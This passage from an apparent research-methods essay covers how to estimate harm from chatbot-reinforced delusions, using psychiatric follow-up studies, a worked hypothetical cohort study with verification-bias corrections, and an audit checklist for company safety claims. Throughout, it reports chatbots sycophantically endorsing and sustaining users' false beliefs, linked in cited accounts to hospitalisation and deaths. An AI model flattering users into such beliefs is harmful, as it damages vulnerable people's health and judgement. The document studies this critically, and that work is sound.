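| Conversations with affected users in a given week | 200 of 2 million | 0.01% |

The largest of these figures is 120 times the smallest. The Vanderbilt result also looks much more alarming when the group is limited to the 45 patients with psychosis whose notes documented AI use. The raters classed 28 of them (62%) as having AI psychosis. That percentage is no better as an estimate of risk, because clinicians are more likely to mention a patient's chatbot use when they think it matters.

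Records are more useful for checking whether another measure detects severe cases. Suppose the 28 Vanderbilt patients had all agreed to share their chat logs, and an LLM judge had flagged the logs of 21. Its sensitivity for cases serious enough to reach a hospital would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 89%. The records could not establish the judge's specificity, because a patient whose notes never mention a chatbot may still have been harmed by one.

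### How patients later judge a forced admission

Users who recover can be asked again, and some will give a different answer. Psychiatrists have studied this mostly in people who did not think they needed to be in hospital. The "thank you" theory is that such patients will eventually be glad someone overruled them.

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, then re-interviewed those they could find a few weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Of the 198 who had first said they needed to be there, 9 (5%) now said they had not. Among involuntarily committed patients who had at first denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it.

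Better mood alone does not seem to explain the change. If patients had become more positive about everything, they should also have remembered their admission as fairer and less coercive, but they did not. Gardner and colleagues found little sign of gratitude, even among patients who now accepted that they had needed treatment. They also raise the possibility that some patients had been unsure all along and found this easier to admit once nobody was pressuring them.

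Patients who already had some insight were more likely to change their minds. Most of those who had accepted at admission that they had a mental illness later agreed that they had needed hospital, compared with 8 of the 23 who had not accepted it. Patients who felt that others had forced them into hospital were less likely to change their minds: 44% did, compared with 72% of those who did not feel forced. If chatbot users respond in the same way, a man whose family took his phone away may be less likely to agree later that he had a problem than one who put it down himself.

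The researchers reached only 62% of the 433 original patients for a second interview. About 104 of the 433 had initially denied needing hospital, and roughly 40 of those 104 were missing from the second interview. The share of the 104 who changed their minds could therefore range from 32%, if all 40 still denied it, to 70%, if none did. Either extreme is unlikely, because the missing patients resembled the others in diagnosis, age and initial beliefs.

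Other studies differ widely on how many involuntary patients later approve of their admission. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covered ten European countries, reports that 62.6% of the patients followed up after three months approved. The follow-up included 1,353 patients, two thirds of the original group. Patients with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder were more likely to disapprove, as were those who had been forcibly medicated. In England, Priebe and colleagues followed involuntary patients from 22 hospitals. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* reports that only 40% of those interviewed again after a year thought their admission had been justified. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found rates from 33% to 81%.

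Some of this spread comes from differences in what patients were asked. A person can believe that treatment helped and still think it was wrong to force it on them. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but little more than a third were pleased to have been admitted. A study of chatbot users should ask separately whether their belief was false, whether the chatbot contributed to it, whether they were worse off, and whether they wish somebody had stepped in.

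These studies suggest that later interviews will identify some of the cases that users denied at the time, perhaps half, and that many of the remaining users will continue to deny harm. Some of those users will be right that they were not harmed. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that some of their patients may never have needed to be in hospital, and that they could not tell which ones.

### What ended the belief

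Researchers have so far interviewed few people who have come out of chatbot-related delusions. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of an online community for people who say they have been through such "spirals". Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants had often started with practical tasks and moved on to grand projects in subjects such as physics or cryptography, and some came to believe that the chatbot was sentient. They had rejected the concerns of people around them, including relatives. One participant said "I was just wrong" after what the researchers call "the break".

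Some participants kept using chatbots after recognising the mistake. One had no plans to give them up because they were too useful for work, and another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. A company that took continued use as a sign of no harm would have been wrong about both.

Published accounts describe delusions ending in different ways. According to Michigan Public, Brooks began to doubt his theory when none of the officials he had contacted replied, even before Gemini rejected it. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis* credits sleep and medication in hospital, where the delusions faded within about a week. Argument seems to have helped Brooks, but it may do little for someone who is acutely psychotic.

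Recovered users can also explain what they hid and why, which no informant could have told researchers at the time. James kept his project quiet because he feared that OpenAI would shut the chatbot down if the company found out. To anyone watching, his secrecy would have looked much like ordinary embarrassment about using a chatbot too much.

Many of these accounts include events that researchers can date. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach one April evening to meet her soulmate. Her trip is evidence of how firmly she believed in him that day, however she remembers it now.

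### Hindsight, support groups and lawsuits

People tend to remember events differently once they know how they turned out. A recovered user may recall having had doubts from the start, because that is less embarrassing, or may recall being completely taken in, because that puts more of the blame on the chatbot. Chat logs can correct some of these errors. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that interviews with many of the same users corroborated their logs. That is reassuring about what was said and done, but a log cannot confirm a user's claim that he would have been fine without the chatbot.

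Researchers can measure hindsight bias directly by asking a user about a particular day before showing him what he wrote. Suppose a man now says he was about 50% sure of his theory on 14 May, but his messages from that day indicate 95%. His memory is off by 45 points, so his recollections of how certain he was on other days deserve less weight. His account of what he feared could still be the best evidence available, because he may never have typed it.

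To get past embarrassment in another way, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, asked nine people with schizophrenia how they would react to someone in the condition described in their own hospital chart. Similarly, a recovered chatbot user could read an anonymised page of his own log and say what he would do if a friend had written it.

Support groups help people who might otherwise have nobody to talk to. Futurism's *Reality Check* describes a group moderator who texted with a mother through the worst nights of her son's crisis. But members also learn a shared vocabulary, including the word "spiral", and a shared explanation of what happened to them. All nine people whom Yang and colleagues interviewed came from such a community, so the study cannot show how many recovered users blame the chatbot. Someone who attributed the same experience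 to drugs or a manic episode would have had no reason to join. Researchers could also recruit through clinics and let participants describe what happened in their own words before introducing any of the group's terms.

Lawsuits give people a reason to emphasise the chatbot's part and play down everything else. Brooks is suing OpenAI, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) counts five wrongful death suits against AI companies. A claimant's account may still be accurate, and a court case may bring out logs that researchers would not otherwise see. But if someone described the episode before hiring a lawyer, researchers should compare that version with the log. They should also ask all participants whether they are suing or thinking about it, and report those answers separately.

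### People who never recover

People who describe a past delusion in a later interview have recovered at least enough to see it as past. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, raters found a recovery in 8 of the 95 written by users themselves and in none of the 90 written by other people. They found ongoing symptoms in 6 of the users' accounts and 24 of the others. The raters agreed poorly about recovery (kappa 0.35), and some accounts may not mention it simply because they were short. Still, a researcher who interviewed only recovered users would learn almost nothing about the people described in those 24 accounts.

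For users who have died, researchers have to rely on logs, records and the people who knew them. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* reports at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases.

Recovery can also be temporary. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose delusions returned three months after her first episode, and who needed another short stay in hospital. She had stopped her antipsychotic medication, gone back on prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots intensively. An interviewer who met her two months after the first episode would have recorded her as recovered, and she might well have agreed. Researchers should therefore interview people more than once, and record the outcome for anyone who drops out as unknown rather than recovered.

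## Planning a study: a worked example

Most of what researchers know about unrecognised harm comes from people who later recovered, complained or reached a hospital. A study that enrols users while they are well and follows all of them does not depend on any of these events. Morrin and colleagues call for prospective studies like this. The study below and its results are hypothetical. It follows 10,000 heavy users of a chatbot for a year to find out how many are harmed by delusion reinforcement.

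### Enrolling people while they are well

At the start, each user answers questions about sleep, mood, unusual beliefs and social life. Each also names an informant, lets the researchers analyse their chatbot logs, and agrees to be contacted later.

The researchers have to decide what "well" means, because heavy users already differ from other people. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, which used a questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis. Among those who used chatbots several times a day, 47% scored above the cut-off for elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users. A high score is not a diagnosis, and turning away everyone above the cut-off could lose the study nearly half of its heavy users, including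 those a chatbot is probably most likely to harm. The researchers should exclude only people who already have a delusion, and record everyone else's score.

### Screening, then interviewing

During the year, the researchers screen everyone with short questionnaires, informant interviews on fixed dates and an LLM judge that reads the logs. They flag a user if any of these sources suggests harm. By the end they have flagged 600 users and left 9,400 unflagged.

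Clinicians then interview all 600 flagged users and a random sample of 300 of the 9,400 unflagged users. A case counts only if two clinicians confirm it. The clinicians are not told which users the screen flagged, because one who knew that a man's wife had reported a concern might question him harder and find more signs of harm. For the same reason, they receive the same kinds of log extracts and informant reports for all 900 users.

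The interviews are expensive, but asking people whether they have had a disorder is a poor substitute. *Psychotic Disorder*, by Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues, reports on England's national mental health surveys, in which clinically trained interviewers examined some of the participants. Only 37.1% of the people they identified as having had a psychotic disorder in the past year thought they had ever had one.

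Suppose the clinicians find 90 cases among the flagged users and 2 among the 300 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 600 | 9,400 |
| Users interviewed | 600 | 300 |
| Cases found | 90 | 2 |
| Users that each interviewed person represents | 1 | 31.3 |
| Estimated cases | 90 | 63 |

Each unflagged person the clinicians interview stands for about 31 people they do not, so the 2 cases stand for about 63:

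missed cases = 2 ÷ 300 × 9,400 ≈ 63

prevalence = (90 + 63) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.5%

sensitivity of the screen = 90 ÷ (90 + 63) ≈ 59%

A researcher who simply added up the cases found would report 92 in 10,000, or 0.9%, and might also say that the screen caught 90 of the 92, or 98%. This error, called verification bias, arises when researchers check flagged people more often than unflagged ones. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients in which a scan seems to detect 91% of cancers, but the corrected figure is 57%.

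Large surveys differ in how they treat people who pass the screen. Brown and colleagues assumed that none of them had a psychotic disorder, even if a later examination found one. In the hypothetical study, that rule would discard the 2 cases and give a prevalence of 0.9%. Morgan, McGrath and colleagues (2014) interviewed 164 people who had passed the screen and 1,825 who had not for Australia's national survey, reported in *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity*, so they did not have to assume that the screen was perfect. Prince (2009), in *The 10/66 dementia research group*, criticises several Indian dementia surveys that examined nobody who had passed the screen, or examined some but did not weight the results properly. He concludes that they underestimated the prevalence of dementia and overstated their precision.

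### How much depends on two people

The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 cases in 300 is 0.08% to 2.4%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the chance of finding two or more cases would be 2.5%, and if it were at the top, the chance of finding two or fewer would also be 2.5%. Among 9,400 people, that range means roughly 8 to 225 missed cases. Prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.1%, and the screen's sensitivity from 29% to 92%.

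Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where one case more or fewer among the 300 changes the results a great deal. The clinicians interviewed every flagged user, so the count of 90 has no sampling error for this cohort.

| Cases found among the 300 | Estimated missed cases | Prevalence | Sensitivity of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 31 | 1.2% | 74% |
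| 2 | 63 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 3 | 94 | 1.8% | 49% |

Even if the clinicians found no cases among the 300, the exact interval would extend to about 115 missed cases. If they wrongly diagnosed one healthy person in the unflagged sample, they would add 31 false cases to the estimate.

Interviewing more unflagged users would narrow the interval. If the clinicians interviewed 1,200 of them and found 8 cases, the estimate would still be 63, but the interval would be about 27 to 123. With money for only 900 interviews, they could interview 200 flagged and 700 unflagged users. This would cut the standard error of the estimated total number of cases from about 44 to about 30, but 400 flagged users would go without an interview, about 60 of whom would be cases.

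The researchers could instead skip the screen and interview 900 of the 10,000 at random. Prince notes that this is more efficient when a screen's sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1.6. Here the sum is about 1.54, and the standard error would be slightly smaller, at 39. But the clinicians would expect to find only about 14 cases rather than 92, which is too few to learn much about who is harmed or which source detects it.

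### Would it have happened anyway?

A clinician's opinion that a chatbot contributed to a delusion does not prove that the user would have stayed well without using it. The study therefore needs a comparison group, such as 10,000 light users who go through the same screening and interviews. The researchers should compare all new delusions in the two groups, whatever their apparent cause, because clinicians will rarely blame a chatbot that someone hardly uses.

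A simple comparison of heavy and light users would still be misleading. Suppose that over a year 4% of people at elevated risk and 0.5% of people at low risk develop a delusion, and that chatbots have no effect. If 47% of heavy users and 26% of light users are at elevated risk, as in Buck and Maheux's survey, 2.1% of heavy users and 1.4% of light users will develop a delusion. Heavy use would appear to raise the risk by half. Comparing heavy and light users who had similar scores at enrolment removes this difference, but not unmeasured differences such as a recent divorce.

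Researchers can roughly check the comparison group against published rates. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of how often new psychotic disorders occur, with breakdowns by age and sex. If light users developed these disorders at several times the published rate for people of the same age and sex, the clinicians would probably be diagnosing too freely.

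The researchers also need to know what changed first. In *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study of Character.AI users, use at the start predicted later well-being only indirectly, through use at follow-up. Participants reported their follow-up use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so the data cannot show which changed first. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, likewise warns that anxious students may be more inclined to seek support from AI.

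Logs and frequent questionnaires can date the changes much more closely.

| Order of events | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The chatbot endorses an idea, then the user grows more certain of it and sleeps less | The chatbot may have contributed |
| The user stops sleeping and grows certain of an idea, then starts using the chatbot all night | Illness probably drove the use, though the chatbot may have made it worse |
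| The user grows certain of an idea that never comes up in the logs | The cause probably lies elsewhere, or in another chatbot |
| Certainty falls during a week without the chatbot and rises again afterwards | The chatbot may be sustaining the belief |

The order of events may not show who influenced whom, because influence can run both ways. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how delusional content passes between users and chatbots. The strongest influence sustaining it was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies. So a user might introduce an idea once, and the chatbot might sustain it for weeks. In such a case, the researchers should record separately who raised the idea and what sustained it.

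Releasing a less sycophantic version early to a random half of the cohort would give stronger evidence than any of these comparisons.

### When the most affected people disappear

The example has so far assumed that every user stays in the study and everyone invited attends the interview, which never happens. Ridout, Keyes and colleagues report in *Methods* that only 29.4% of eligible households took part in England's 2023/4 survey. Of the participants who met the survey's screening criteria for psychosis, 41% had a clinical examination.

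Illness makes people less likely to take part in studies. *Employment trajectories until midlife in schizophrenia and other psychoses* followed people born in northern Finland in 1966. Of those with schizophrenia, 64% were missing from the survey at age 46, compared with 35% of those without psychosis. If harmed chatbot users and other users dropped out at those rates, a true prevalence of 1.5% would appear as 0.8% among those who remained. Lower participation can also precede the illness. In *Association of Genetic Risk for Schizophrenia With Nonparticipation Over Time*, Martin, Tilling and colleagues (2016) found that mothers and children with a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia were more likely to miss questionnaires and visits.

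Researchers can calculate how much refusals might affect the results. Suppose 120 of the 600 flagged users refuse an interview, and the clinicians find 72 cases among the other 480. Of the 300 unflagged users, 30 refuse, and the clinicians find 2 cases among the other 270.

| Assumption about the people who refused | Cases among the 600 flagged | Cases among the 9,400 unflagged | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
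| None is a case (best case) | 72 | 63 | 1.3% |
| They have the same rate as those interviewed | 90 | 70 | 1.6% |
| They have three times the rate | 126 | 84 | 2.1% |
| All are cases (worst case) | 192 | 1,003 | 11.9% |

The worst case, in which all 30 unflagged refusers are deluded, is not believable, but it is worth reporting because it shows that 30 refusals in the unflagged group could matter far more than 120 in the flagged group. The researchers should therefore spend most of their effort on persuading those 30 to take part, for example by offering a short telephone interview. They can also check the refusers' logs and early questionnaires. If these look like everyone else's, the second row is plausible, but if many refusers stopped answering just as their use of the chatbot rose sharply, the third row may be too optimistic.

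If a user names no informant, the researchers should record "no informant" rather than "no harm reported", because only the questionnaires and the logs could have flagged that user. Suppose 1,880 of the 9,400 unflagged users have no informant. A random sample of 300 would include only about 60 of them. The clinicians could instead interview 150 users without an informant and 150 with one, as long as they weight the results so that each person interviewed represents about 12.5 users in the first group and about 50 in the second.

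A case definition can also miss people whose informants say nothing. Prince describes surveys in Chennai in which 0.9% of older people met a definition of dementia that required evidence of decline and social impairment, which informants there seldom reported. The figure was 7.5% under a definition that combined cognitive tests, an interview and an informant's report. The tests may have been too harsh, or relatives may have thought decline was normal at that age or been too respectful to mention it. The chatbot study should therefore report separately how many people would have been cases if anyone had confirmed their losses.

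### Consent before and during an illness

The consent users give at enrolment determines whom researchers may contact and what they may ask. The informant must also agree. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a different purpose. An adult user can nominate someone the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm, and the feature becomes active only if that person accepts.

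A user who falls ill may still be able to decide whether to join a study. Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018), in *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, assessed 84 inpatients with schizophrenia and related psychoses. Of these, 51% had the capacity to decide about joining a research project, but only 31% could decide about their own treatment. Inability to decide about treatment was most strongly associated with poor insight, and inability to decide about research with disordered thinking. All four patients with delusional disorder, perhaps the closest match to a calm user with one fixed false belief, could decide about research but not about treatment.

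The project collected biological samples and medical data. Spencer and colleagues chose it because they thought that deciding whether to take part would not require insight. That decision may be harder for a study of chatbot harm. A man who believes he has made a great discovery might agree to an interview because he thinks the clinicians have come to verify it. Someone independent of the study should therefore check his capacity to consent before the interview.

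*Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* describes a trial that dealt with this problem. An independent professional or a standard structured interview established whether each person had the capacity to consent. Those who lacked it could join the early treatment phase if they agreed and a surrogate decision-maker consented. Participants had to be well enough to consent for themselves before they could be randomised.

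Advance consent does not let researchers override a refusal. Spencer and colleagues state that researchers always respect a person's objection to taking part, whatever the person's capacity. If a user enrols in January and tells the researchers in June to leave his sister alone, they must do so, even if they suspect a delusion is the reason. He then counts as missing in the calculation above. If he instead stops replying, his earlier permission to contact her still stands.

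### Who learns what, and when researchers must act

The consent form should state what each person will learn.

| Person | What they learn | What the researchers withhold |
|---|---|---|
| User | The whole plan at enrolment, including when confidentiality ends, and later the clinicians' opinion if they want it | The informant's answers |
| Informant | The questions, and whom to call if worried | The logs, and whether the screen flagged the user |
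| Clinician | The same kinds of evidence about every user | The screening result |
| Chatbot company | Results for groups | Names and individual findings |
| Emergency service | What it needs to find and help someone in danger | Everything else |

Researchers must write down in advance when they will intervene. If someone has a plan for suicide or violence, or has stopped eating, a clinician should call that day and tell other people only what they need to know. If someone has a delusion but is in no immediate danger, the clinician should explain the concern and offer a referral, which the user may decline. Medication is a harder case because a user who has secretly stopped taking an antipsychotic may be safe today and in hospital next month. Researchers should therefore state on the consent form whether they will tell the user's doctor.

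A promise to act on danger helps only if someone reads the logs in time. If the judge runs once a month, a suicide plan could be four weeks old before anyone sees it. The study should either scan for danger every day or tell users plainly that nobody is watching. ChatGPT has a feature that can alert a person the user has named. OpenAI says trained people review every alert before it goes out, and that it aims to do this in under an hour. ChatGPT tells the user that the company may contact that person, and the alert includes none of the conversation. But the feature covers only self-harm, so a frightened user like Allan Brooks might never trigger it.

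Researchers who run anonymous studies avoid these duties but cannot offer the same help. Buck and Maheux gave all their participants information about crisis support, but they could not have called anyone whose answers were alarming, because they did not know who the participants were.

False alarms also do harm, and 510 of the 600 flagged users are not cases. If the researchers wrote to the family of every flagged user, they would needlessly frighten 510 families to reach 90. Some users would lose a relative's trust, and someone who already feared surveillance would learn that strangers had read his messages and contacted his family. A flag should therefore lead only to an interview invitation, worded the same way for all 900 people invited. Even this is not fully private, because anyone who knows the design can work out that two thirds of them were flagged.

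The researchers also cannot help about 61 of the harmed users, because they can estimate how many there are but cannot identify them. When the interviews are over, the researchers should send everyone a description of the warning signs and a phone number to call for help.

### Auditing a claim that users report no harm

*Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia* judges surveys by how they chose participants, which participants dropped out, how they measured the outcome, how they analysed the data and which population they covered. The checklist below adapts those criteria to a company's claim that its chatbot is safe because users report no harm.

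| Ask | Be suspicious if |
|---|---|
| Whom could the survey reach? | It covered only current users, so it left out people who had quit, died or gone into hospital |
| Who answered? | The company gives no response rate, or does not compare the logs of people who answered with those of people who did not |
| Who dropped out? | The company treats people who vanished as well, or leaves them out without a best-case and worst-case calculation |
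| What did it ask? | It asked about satisfaction or "harm" and not about sleep, money, medication and beliefs |
| Who else supplied evidence? | Every figure depends on the user's own judgement |
| Did clinicians interview people who reported no harm? | They saw none, or saw only people whom something else had flagged |
| How many cases could the survey have missed? | The company gives a single figure with no interval |
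| Does it report heavy users separately? | One average covers people who use the chatbot for ten minutes a week and people who use it for ten hours a day |
| Compared with whom? | There is no comparison group, or the groups already differed at the start |
| Who decided what to publish? | The company chose the outcomes after seeing the data |

Suppose a company announces that 99% of the 5,000 users who answered its survey reported no harm. An auditor asks clinicians to interview a random 300 of the 4,950 who reported none, and they find no cases. This is encouraging, but the exact interval still extends to about 60 harmed users among the 4,950, more than the 50 who reported harm.
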